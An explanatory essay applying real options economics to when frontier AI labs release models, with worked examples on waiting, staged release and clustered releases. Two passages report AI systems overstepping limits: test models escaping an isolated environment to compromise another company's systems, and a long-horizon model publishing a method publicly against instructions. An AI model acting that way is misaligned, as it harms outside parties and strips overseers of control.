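# Real options and the bunching of frontier AI releases

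## The release decision and the terms used to describe it

When an AI company finishes training a new model, it has to decide who may use the model and when. It makes this decision with incomplete information. Tests before release cover only the uses and failures that testers anticipated, and the public will find others. The company can release the model now and learn from what happens, or learn more first and release it later.

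OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* reported that, after more evaluations, the company believed Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The further testing had changed what OpenAI knew about Astra and therefore which safeguards the model needed.

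Economists use real options theory to study decisions that have uncertain outcomes and are hard to reverse. Its central idea is that waiting may be better than acting now, even when acting now looks profitable on average. Do uncertainty and irreversibility give AI labs, and the organisations that use their models, reason to hold capabilities back? If so, does the waiting end in bursts of releases?

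### From training to downloadable weights

A lab has options between secrecy and full release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. Five steps are enough for questions of timing.

| Step | Who can use the model | What the lab can still undo | What it cannot undo |
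|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | The researchers who build it | It can stop the run or delete the model | Damage outside the lab during a test |
| Internal deployment | The lab's own staff | It can pause access or add safeguards | Leaks of the model or of ideas |
| Restricted release | Selected outside organisations | It can update or shut down every hosted copy | Whatever partners have learned or passed on |
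| Public access through a service | Anyone, or any paying customer | It can block users, or change or withdraw the model | Copied outputs, disclosed vulnerabilities, lost reputation |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | It can offer a newer version, which users may ignore | The release itself |

A lab that postpones release has not put off every irreversible consequence, because harm can begin at the stages at the top of the table. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), now describes risks as emerging earlier, during development.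 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Internal deployment means that a lab uses its own model for real work, before or without releasing it to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when the model is not yet operational, and from external deployment to customers. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards and more access to company systems than any customer would get. These versions can also change continuously, with no numbered releases, so it may be hard to say exactly when a model became usable. Public models generate user reports, press coverage and independent analysis,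 but outsiders learn only what labs choose to disclose about internal ones. Most evidence about how long labs hold models back therefore comes from the labs.

The meaning of "deploy" is also unclear in law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the term could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use.

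Internal access is easy to withdraw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. But it could not take back a method that the model disclosed in the same episode. The model had found a better way to train a small language model and posted it to a public code repository, although its instructions were to share the results only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. Six successive record entries cited it, including one from a rival's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

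In a restricted release, the lab gives access only to selected outside organisations. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting this way, with the model on the provider's own servers, so that the provider can update or shut down every copy with little disruption and has time to find faults while few people are exposed to them. The provider keeps this control only while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay secure. Solaiman describes a 2022 case in which Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

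Public release means access for the general public or for any paying customer, whether or not they can download the weights. The developer keeps considerable control when users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises "structured access", an idea from the researcher Toby Shevlane, as a controlled interface through which a developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Withdrawing the service does not undo the effects of earlier use. If a user has found a flaw in widely used software with the model's help and published it, the flaw stays public. Rivals still know what the model could do, and customers who built products on it remember losing access.

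A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights once they are published, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer can also no longer see who uses the model and for what, and a repair works only if downstream users choose to install it. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more cautious triggers in their tests before an open release than before a hosted one. However, they add that running and modifying the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. An irreversible release can still have limited reach, at least until hardware gets cheaper.

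There is generally a gap between release and use. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between a component being available and people having the resources and skills to use it. One of the meanings of "overhang" discussed below involves the same distinction.

### Release as a real option

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse step at a time of one's choosing. For example, suppose an oil company leases land with the right to drill. Drilling costs $10 million, which the company cannot get back, and the oil is equally likely to turn out to be worth $18 million or $6 million. Drilling today earns $2 million on average. If the company can instead learn the oil's value by waiting a year, it will drill only if the oil is worth $18 million. It then earns $8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $4 million on average (ignoring interest).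 The $2 million difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a decision-maker gains by being able to learn more before committing, compared with deciding now or never.

The result depends on irreversibility, the part of a decision's cost or harm that remains after the decision is withdrawn. If the company could recover its full $10 million when the news was bad, drilling today would also earn $4 million on average, and waiting would add nothing. The same logic suggests that a lab has more reason to hesitate over releasing downloadable weights than over launching a hosted service it can switch off.

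A lab deciding when to release weighs the option value against the cost of delay, which is what it loses by waiting, such as revenue, market share or its lead over rivals. The release threshold is the value a model must reach before releasing it beats waiting. It rises with uncertainty and falls as the cost of delay rises. Other firms also affect the decision. In the lease example, a neighbour may drain the same reservoir, which gives the company a reason for preemption, or acting early to stop a rival from acting first. The neighbour's well may also show, at no cost to the company, whether there is oil in the ground, which is an information spillover that benefits the firm that moves second.

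*A Real-Options-Aware Multi-Criteria Framework for Ex-Ante Real Estate Redevelopment Use Selection* (2026) describes holders of real options as able to defer, stage, abandon or reconfigure a project as uncertainty resolves. It also notes that economists often see temporarily underused land as a rational response to irreversibility. A lab stages a release when it moves a model from internal use to a few partners and then to the public. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between the stages.

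A delay is an option in this sense only if it meets certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, takes three from earlier work by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a real decision when the time comes. AI labs meet these conditions imperfectly. A rival can make the right to release worth much less by launching a similar model first. The Hugging Face incident suggests that the downside of keeping a powerful model in-house is not tightly limited. A lab that will launch on a fixed date whatever its tests show has no option, because it has no real decision left to make.

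### Holding periods, takeoff and bunching

The holding period is the time between when a model becomes usable inside the lab and its public release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, puts this period at "months" for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but gives no dates for individual models. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model inside labs and the best publicly available model.

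The capability gap between a lab's internal and public models can change even if the lab holds each model for the same length of time before release. AI Frontiers cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, if a lab holds each model for three and a half months, its internal model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as its public one can. If the doubling time then falls to three and a half months, the same holding period produces a twofold gap, even though the lab has not become more secretive.

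Forecasters describe takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, by its speed and smoothness. The timing of releases can affect how smooth takeoff appears, because progress that looks steady to a lab's staff can look like a series of jumps to people who see only the released models.

Bunching means that releases, or gains in released capability, come closer together in time than independent decisions would produce. The comparison is necessary because some launches will fall in the same week by chance, so a fortnight with many releases is weak evidence of bunching.

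"Bunching" can mean two different things. In **single-lab bunching**, one developer saves up improvements and releases them together in one jump. *Real Option AI* (2025) gives a mathematical model of this pattern, in which one firm's releases consist of long quiet spells, bursts of small reversible updates, and rarer large changes that are hard to reverse. In **cross-lab bunching**, several developers release close together. They may be reacting to the same event, trying to get ahead of one another, or following a rival whose launch resolved an uncertainty they all shared.

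Clusters of release dates and jumps in capability can each occur without the other. A lab that ships one large upgrade every January produces annual jumps in capability even if no other lab releases anything that month. Five labs that each ship a minor update in the same week produce a cluster of dates but hardly any jump in capability. Counting release dates would detect the cluster but miss the January jumps, so researchers testing for bunching have to state which kind they are looking for.

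### Three things called overhang

Capability overhang is capability that exists, or could quickly exist, but is not yet in use. Writers apply the term to three situations.

One kind of overhang is the stock of finished models that labs have not released. The internal-public gap measures how far these models are ahead of public ones. A lab can shrink this overhang in a day by deciding to release a model.

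"Capability overhang" can also mean abilities that the public already has but mostly doesn't use. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, OpenAI found that heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured by the text the model generates while working through a problem. Even among active users of the paid business version, 19% had never used data analysis. These figures are only a loose measure of wasted capability, since someone with simple questions doesn't need long reasoning. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in getting people to use its product more.

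An older version of this second sense concerns abilities that nobody has discovered yet. In a 2023 remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of GPT-4's abilities when it came out, and that people would discover them over the coming years. If he is right, a lab can learn only so much by waiting, because some of what it wants to know appears only after release.

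The remaining sense is about computing power. Suppose labs agree to stop training larger models for two years while chip factories keep running. When the pause ends, the labs could use all the new chips at once to train a model far larger than the last one. In this sense, the means to build an advanced model quickly have accumulated, but the model does not exist yet.

Releasing a held-back model reduces the lab's stock of unreleased abilities, but it adds to those that are public and unused until people learn what the model can do. It has no direct effect on the number of unused chips.

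### Three claims to test

The argument that links real options to bursts of AI progress has three parts, and any of them could be wrong.

Labs hold models for months, but this does not establish that they wait because of uncertainty, since other motives produce the same delay. For example, AI Frontiers argues that a lab whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell it to competitors. Such a lab might keep the model to itself even if it knew everything about the model's risks. The option account needs evidence that labs wait longer when they know less, or that they release once they have learned something.

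The claim that waiting produces bursts does not follow from the first claim. If every lab holds every model for four months, all releases arrive four months later with the same spacing. Bursts require something more, such as a lab that holds improvements until they add up to a high threshold for release, or an event that leads several labs to stop waiting at the same time.

When releases come in bursts, a forecaster who extrapolates from public models may underestimate what labs already have, and a regulator may face several new systems at once. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, describes a dilemma for governments that resembles the labs' own, because early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave society exposed. Labs could ease that dilemma by waiting if, as AI Frontiers suggests, the holding period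 is used as an "adaptation buffer" in which, for example, security firms repair software before attackers get the same tools. The buffer helps only if someone outside the lab knows what is coming.

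## Why uncertainty can make it worth waiting to release

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made an early version of the argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth undeveloped. Preserving the land for now leaves both choices open, because it can still be developed later, whereas development can't be undone. Preservation therefore has an extra value, since people can make the later decision using whatever they have learned by then. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

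Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The rest of this section applies the idea to a single lab with no rivals.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished a model and thinks there is a 30% chance it has a serious flaw. Releasing the model earns 100 if it is sound and loses 150 if it is flawed. Releasing it now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 on average, so a lab that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing would release it now.

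Now suppose a few months of testing would show for certain whether the model has the flaw, but the delay would cost a fifth of the earnings. After testing, the lab releases the model only if it is sound. The lab has a 70% chance of earning 80 and otherwise earns nothing, so waiting is worth 56. That is 31 more than releasing immediately, because the lab avoids an expected loss of 45 and gives up expected earnings of 14.

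This result does not depend on the lab disliking risk. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a firm that can hedge away all the price risk of a new factory and still does better by waiting. Similarly, if an insurer offered the lab a fair contract that guaranteed it 25 for releasing immediately, the lab should still prefer to wait, which is worth 56 on average.

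Waiting is worth less when delay reduces earnings more. It is worth 70 times the fraction of earnings that remains after the delay, so its value falls below 25 if less than about 36% remains. A less accurate test also makes waiting worth less. If the test catches only two thirds of flaws and raises no false alarms, waiting is worth 41. If it catches fewer than about 31% of flaws, the lab should release immediately.

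The gain from waiting nearly disappears if the lab can withdraw a flawed model quickly enough to limit the loss to 50, because releasing now is then worth 55 and waiting is worth 56. The lab would make the same calculation if the loss were still 150 but 100 of it fell on other people. It would gain only 1 by waiting, while the lab and the public together would gain 31. A lab can therefore have little reason of its own to wait even when a release could do lasting harm.

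### Quasi-option value and real option value

A second measure comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Writers sometimes equate it with quasi-option value, but *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two measure different things.

Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker waits. Here it is the difference between the payoff from waiting with the test and the payoff from waiting without it. A lab that waits, learns nothing and then releases gets 56 − 45 = 11. With the test it gets 56, so the quasi-option value is 56 − 11 = 45.

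Dixit and Pindyck's measure, real option value, is the option value of waiting from the oil-lease example. Here it is 31, the value of waiting for the test (56) minus the value of releasing now (25). Traeger also gives a formula that connects the two measures. In this example, real option value equals the quasi-option value (45) plus the value of a later release without learning (11) minus the value of releasing now (25), which is again 31.

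Quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. Suppose a lab that delays would keep only 30% of the earnings. Waiting with the test is then worth 21. Without the test, a late release would lose money on average, so the lab would drop the model and get nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 21, but releasing now is worth 25, so the real option value is zero. To justify waiting, a lab has to show that its tests would be informative and also compare the value of that information with the cost of delay.

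### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980; journal version 1983) gives a rule for when to commit. The decision-maker should go ahead if the cost of delay is greater than the expected mistake, which is the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In the example, the cost of delay is 14 and the expected mistake is 0.3 × 150 = 45, so the lab should wait.

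In this rule, the expected loss from a mistaken release does not depend on the size of the possible good outcomes. Suppose a sound model might earn either 50 or 150, with equal chances, instead of a certain 100. The lab is now more uncertain about its earnings, but it would release a sound model in either case. Learning which figure is right would not change its decision, so waiting still gains 31. But if the loss from a flaw rises from 150 to 200, the gain from waiting rises to 46.

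Economists call this the bad news principle. Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, finds that it also holds in models where profits change continuously. In these models, changing only sufficiently high profits can leave the level of profit that triggers investment the same.

Good prospects can still affect timing by making delay more expensive. If a sound model would earn 300 and waiting still costs a fifth of that, releasing now is worth 165 and waiting is worth 168. The gain from waiting has almost disappeared, although the flaw is as likely and as harmful as before. The bad news principle holds the cost of delay fixed, but for a commercial lab that cost probably grows with the size of the market.

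Expected value is therefore a poor guide to when to release. A minor update that will certainly earn 5 should go out immediately, while the model with an expected value of 25 should wait. Multiplying all the stakes by ten raises the value of an immediate release to 250, but it also raises the gain from waiting to 310. Bernanke gives a similar case in which a huge increase in the returns to every kind of investment can drive current investment to zero, because it makes the information even more valuable.

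Bernanke notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision whether to wait. Without the test, the lab in the example gets 11 by waiting and 25 by releasing, even though the chance of a flaw is still 30%.

The value of learning depends on how much the decision-maker already knows. Bernanke represents an investor's experience as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good result. Each new observation adds a marble. If seven of ten marbles are white, one bad observation lowers the estimate from 70% to 64%, but if 700 of 1,000 are white, the estimate hardly changes. In Bernanke's model, the investor with fewer marbles commits less. This suggests that AI labs have reason to wait longer before releasing an unfamiliar kind of model than before releasing a routine upgrade, as long as tests can resolve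 the doubts.

### The release threshold when news keeps arriving

A single test rarely answers all of a lab's questions. Prices, demand and evidence about risks keep changing, so the lab needs a rule it can apply at any time. The release threshold in such a rule is usually a multiple of the cost of releasing.

Pindyck's factory example shows where the multiple comes from. The factory makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 today. Next year, the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the factory is worth $1,100 on average. If it costs $800, building now gains $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises gains $386. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642, because the first-year sale lost by waiting then outweighs the protection against a low price. The firm should therefore build immediately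 only if the factory is worth at least about 1.7 times its cost.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1986, extend this reasoning to a project whose value changes all the time. The value moves up and down by random percentages, and the firm can wait as long as it likes. Under reasonable assumptions, they find, the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Pindyck gives the general rule as:

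V\* = I × b / (b − 1)

where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V\* is the release threshold.
- I is the cost of going ahead, which the firm cannot recover.
- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- δ (delta) is the yearly cost of delay, as a share of the project's value. It equals the return that investors require on the project minus the rate at which they expect its value to grow.
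- σ (sigma) is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value.
- b is a number greater than 1 that combines r, δ and σ.

The rule comes from two conditions. While the firm waits, its option is worth a × V^b, where V is the project's current value and a is a constant. At the threshold V\*, the option must be worth what the firm gets by using it, so a × V\*^b = V\* − I. The slope of the option's value must also equal 1 there, so that a small change in V affects the option and the project equally. Otherwise, the firm could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. Solving the two equations gives V\* = I × b / (b − 1).

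The table gives the resulting multiple, V\*/I, with interest at 4%.

| Yearly cost of delay | Volatility 20% | Volatility 60% | Volatility 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

For a lab, the cost I includes launch costs and any lasting damage that the lab expects from release and would have to bear. It excludes the money spent on training, which the lab cannot get back by keeping the model private. I may be small for a hosted model that the lab can withdraw, in which case even 6.3 times I is a low threshold. Publishing the weights can make I much larger.

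Greater volatility raises the threshold, but it can also shorten the wait, because the project's value swings more widely and may reach the threshold sooner. *The Radical Innovation Investment Decision Refined* (Bilkic, Gries and Naudé, 2013) cites earlier models in which more uncertainty leads to earlier investment. The value may also never reach the threshold, so some models that a lab is right to hold back will never be released. In the case where the multiple is 2, a project worth exactly its cost today has only a 50% chance of ever doubling in value.

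### Obsolescence, breakthroughs and backlashes

At a volatility of 60%, raising the cost of delay from 4% to 50% a year lowers the multiple from 6.3 to about 1.4. This is below the multiple of 2 for a project with 20% volatility and a low cost of delay. Fast obsolescence can therefore cancel the effect of uncertainty, but it does not always do so. If volatility is 100%, the multiple is about 2 even with a 50% cost of delay.

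If investors require only the 4% interest rate, a cost of delay of 50% means they expect the model's value to shrink at a continuous rate of 46% a year, which leaves about 63% after twelve months. That is fast for a factory, but it may be realistic for an AI model if better ones appear every few months. McDonald and Siegel report the same effect. With interest at 5% and volatility at about 55%, their multiple falls from 4.79 when the project's value has no trend to 1.56 when they expect it to fall by 25% a year.

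McDonald and Siegel describe an "unprotected innovator" whose product others can copy, or make worthless with a better version, while the innovator waits. They find that a risk of sudden worthlessness has the same effect on the decision as a higher interest rate. In the case with 60% volatility and no trend in value, one such event every two years on average would lower the multiple from 6.3 to about 1.8. The calculation treats these events as accidents, although rivals can also cause them deliberately. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a race to act first to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment despite the uncertainty.

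Sudden changes can also benefit the firm. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies real options theory to investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It adds unpredictable jumps in value to represent research breakthroughs and setbacks. It follows the 2013 model by Bilkic and colleagues, in which a firm pays for research in every period and keeps choosing whether to launch what it has or continue. The profit from a launch can jump up after a technical advance, or down after a failure or a competitor's announcement. It can jump again after the launch, for example when imitators arrive or new markets open.

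Gries and Naudé conclude that the average size and frequency of the jumps determine how long a firm should pursue AGI and how much it should spend. They add that the effort may take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. In *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the work, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) expect that government-funded agencies or a few large corporations will most likely be the ones to invent AGI, if anyone does.

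These papers are mainly about whether to keep developing a technology. A lab with a finished model faces a narrower question, but the jumps still matter. If the lab expects a breakthrough soon, it may skip its current model and release the better one instead. A sudden public backlash, such as one after an accident, is bad news that can make a lab glad it waited. But waiting helps only if the backlash is likely to come before the planned release. If it could come at any time over the next ten years, a three-month delay avoids very little of the risk.

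### When only release teaches

The argument so far assumes that the lab learns by waiting. If some faults appear only in public use, the lab learns nothing useful about them by holding the model back, so uncertainty about those faults is a reason to make a small release early.

*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) analyses projects that proceed in stages. Each stage costs money and reveals more about the final benefit, and the decision-maker can stop after any of them. For example, an oil company may pay for a seismic survey even when drilling looks unprofitable on average, because it would drill if the result were good and would lose only the price of the survey otherwise. Roberts and Weitzman also mention marketing a new product as something a firm can do in stages.

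They find that greater uncertainty lowers the expected benefit needed to justify the next stage. In their main model, the final benefit has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the expected cost of finishing the project. If the standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times that cost, it can be worth continuing even when the expected final benefit is slightly negative, because the decision-maker can stop if the outcome looks bad and still gain from a very good one. Bernanke also notes that learning by doing can be a reason to invest under uncertainty.

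In the earlier example, suppose that only real use can reveal the flaw, and that the lab first releases the model to a tenth of its intended users. If this produces a tenth of the usual gain or loss, it is worth 2.5 on average. If it also shows whether the model is sound, the lab can later release a sound model to the other nine tenths, losing the usual fifth of the earnings to the delay. This later release is worth 0.9 × 56 = 50.4. The whole plan is worth 52.9, compared with 25 for an immediate full release and 11 for waiting without learning.

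The small step can make sense even when a full release does not. If the chance of a flaw is 50%, an immediate full release loses 25 on average, while the staged plan is worth 33.5. If a sound model would instead earn 200 and a flawed one would lose 250, the full release still loses 25 on average, but the staged plan is worth 69.5. The wider spread of outcomes makes the trial more valuable because the lab can stop after a bad result.

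This argument depends on the first step having small consequences as well as few users. That may be true of a hosted model with limited access if its faults harm its users one at a time. But if the model helps one of those users carry out a major attack, it may do most of its damage during the trial. A lab also cannot test the release of a model's weights by publishing only some of them. Finally, the trial has to reveal what a full release would do, and even a large group of cooperative testers may never try what a few hostile users would attempt immediately.

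## How separate decisions to wait can end in a burst of releases

A release threshold explains why one lab waits, but not why several labs would stop waiting at the same time. Labs have different costs, test results and customers, so their thresholds differ and their models reach those thresholds on different dates. If labs finish models at random times through the year, and how long each lab holds its model doesn't depend on what the others do, then the release dates are also random and no more bunched than the finishing dates.

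When labs wait independently, their releases can even end up further apart. If five labs finish models in the same week and hold them for between one and six months, the releases come out over about five months.

Releases bunch across labs only if something connects the labs' decisions, and the simplest connection is a shared uncertainty. Suppose five labs each have a finished model, worth 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 2.8 times the cost of releasing it, and the cost of delay is 10% a year. While the volatility of the models' value is 60%, the threshold for release is 3.1 times the cost, so all five labs wait. Then a court ruling unexpectedly settles a question about liability, which leaves the models' average value unchanged but cuts volatility to 20%. The threshold falls to 1.3 times the cost, and four of the five labs release at once without reacting to one another.

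Economists have also found ways for bursts to arise without any outside news.

### Fixed costs and saved-up improvements

For each release, a lab has to run safety tests, write documentation, get legal approval and help customers switch. The amount of work hardly depends on how much the model has improved, so a lab that improves its model a little every week saves up the improvements and releases them together.

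Let K be the cost of a release, a the improvement the lab makes each month, and h the monthly loss from holding back one unit of improvement. If the lab releases every T months, its unreleased improvement grows from zero to aT and averages aT/2. Its average monthly cost is therefore:

K/T + haT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

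T = √(2K / (ha))

With ha = 1 and K = 8, the best interval is four months. Quadrupling K to 32 doubles the interval to eight months and also doubles the jump in capability at each release. Inventory managers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time.

Faster research makes releases both more frequent and larger. If the monthly improvement quadruples while K stays at 8, the interval halves to two months and each release contains twice as much improvement. If h rises because rivals are catching up and each month of delay costs more, the lab also releases more often, but in smaller steps.

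The formula contains no uncertainty, so regular jumps are not evidence that a lab is waiting to learn. If the value of the improvements fluctuates, the lab does better to release once they are valuable enough than to follow a schedule, so the gaps between releases become uneven.

Fixed costs lead each lab to bunch its own improvements into occasional releases, but they don't make different labs release at the same time. Ten labs that each release every four months could all be at different points in their cycles. Competition may even leave one firm making all the upgrades. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, study an industry in which technology keeps improving and each upgrade has a lump-sum cost. When two firms compete purely on price, one of them makes every upgrade, and the effort to stay ahead uses up all its profit. Other forms of competition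 need not have this result.

### Waiting for another lab to go first

When a firm decides to act, others can infer some of what it knows. Grenadier (1999), in *Information Revelation through Option Exercise*, gives the examples of constructing an office building, drilling an exploratory oil well and committing to research on a new drug. Releasing an AI model can reveal even more, because outsiders can see how it performs. This information spillover gives each lab a reason to let a rival release first.

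The lab in the earlier example has a model with a 30% chance of a serious flaw, worth 25 if released now. Suppose a second lab has built a model with the same method, and either both models have the flaw or neither does. No test can find the flaw, so the labs can learn whether their models have it only when one of them releases. Each period of delay costs a fifth of the earnings, and neither lab takes customers from the other.

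If a lab knew that its rival would release now, it would wait, since waiting would be worth 56, just as it was with a perfect test. If it knew that its rival would never release, it would go ahead immediately, since waiting would teach it nothing. When neither lab has an agreed role, the balanced outcome is for each to release with some probability p in every period. This probability must make releasing and waiting equally good:

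25 = p × 56 + (1 − p) × 20

The 20 is the value of being in the same position one period later, a fifth less than 25. Solving the equation gives p = 5/36, or about 14%. The chance that at least one of the two labs releases in a given period is about 26%, so the first release comes after about four periods on average.

With ten labs, each has nine others to learn from, and p falls to about 1.6%. The first release comes after about 6.5 periods on average. The other labs release their models in the next period if the first proves sound, and drop them if it proves flawed. An outsider therefore sees a long quiet spell and one release, and then usually either nine more or none. However many labs there are, the average wait for the first release never exceeds 7.2 periods, so adding labs mainly makes the burst bigger.

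This delay cancels the whole benefit of learning from others. Each of the ten labs starts with an expected value of 25, the same as if it could learn nothing from its rivals. If the labs agreed that one of them should release immediately, their combined expected value would be 25 + 9 × 56 = 529 instead of 250. They could get the same result without an agreement if they all expected a particular lab to go first. In an industry with a habitual leader, the followers may therefore release in a bunch without a quiet period before the leader's release.

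The example simplifies the model in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994). In the original model, some firms have an opportunity to invest, and each firm knows only about its own. Returns are likely to be higher when more firms have one. When a firm invests, the others learn that it had an opportunity. If few firms invest, the rest conclude that opportunities are probably rare, and they may all give up even though investing would have been profitable.

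In Chamley and Gale's model, when there are very many firms, investment stays negligible for a while and then either surges or collapses. When firms lose little by waiting, they almost never make unprofitable investments, because they wait until they are nearly certain of a profit. But they may still fail to make profitable ones. Labs could likewise miss profitable releases if each took its rivals' silence as a sign that the rivals' tests had gone badly.

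A burst of releases can look out of proportion to the event that set it off. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, explain this with three stages. At first, firms follow their routines, which keep their information private. Then some firms' information crosses a threshold, and they change course. Other firms learn from the change and react. For example, several labs might each have had encouraging test results for months before one of them acted on its own.

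Labs can release soon after a leader without copying it. Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, show that decisions cluster when people can choose when to act, even if everyone uses information efficiently. The people with the most extreme information act first, and everyone learns something about what the others know as time passes. For example, if the labs with the best test results lose most by waiting, a month without releases suggests that no lab has outstanding results. When one lab releases, the others can combine that news with their own results and may reach a decision within days.

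All of this depends on followers keeping most of their earnings. Suppose labs that release first, alone or together, still earn 100 from a sound model, but a lab that follows earns only 40. Even if a rival is certain to release now, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 40 = 22.4, which is less than 25, so every lab releases immediately.

Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, analyse this conflict between the first firm's larger market share and the second firm's free information. In their model, the firms either try to preempt each other or enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to move. If neither invests, the war of attrition can turn into preemption, so a long quiet period may end in a race even though no rival has released anything.

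### Racing to be first and fear of starting a race

Preemption makes firms act earlier, but not necessarily together. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. The threat of preemption makes the firms equally well off, because if going first paid better, the other firm would go slightly earlier, and so on until the cost of moving early cancelled the advantage. The firms then adopt at different times. But if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can also wait and adopt together at a late date.

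*Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that with three or more firms, racing by itself can produce a cluster of entries. In the paper's model, the cost of entering a market falls over time, each firm's profit falls as more firms enter, and firms learn nothing from one another. The table shows entry dates calculated from the cost and profit figures in the paper's examples, with a discount rate of 10% a year.

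| Yearly profit per firm when one, two or three firms have entered | First entry (year) | Second entry (year) | Third entry (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 300 (only two firms exist) | 10.1 | 13.0 | – |
| 440, 300, 150 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| 440, 240, 150 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 15.9 |

With only two firms, one enters in year 10.1, although it would have waited until year 11.4 if it had been sure of going first. Its rival waits until year 13.0, when the cost is lower.

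A third firm changes this by giving firms a reason to race for second place. The second entrant earns 300 a year until the third enters and cuts its profit to 150. The race brings the second entry forward to year 11.0. No firm enters before then to have the market to itself for a while, because delaying entry still saves more each year than the 440 it would earn alone. The first two firms therefore enter together.

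If two firms in the market would earn only 240 each, the race to be second is weaker. The second firm enters later, so it becomes worthwhile to enter first and have the market alone for a while, and the entry dates separate again.

Small differences in profit can determine which entries cluster. In an example with five firms, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler find no cluster when each firm earns 300 once three have entered. At 308, the second and third entries happen together, and at 316, the first three do. If AI labs behave like the firms in this model, their releases are likely to bunch when second place is worth nearly as much as first and much more than third. Second place might have that value if most large customers wanted two suppliers but not three.

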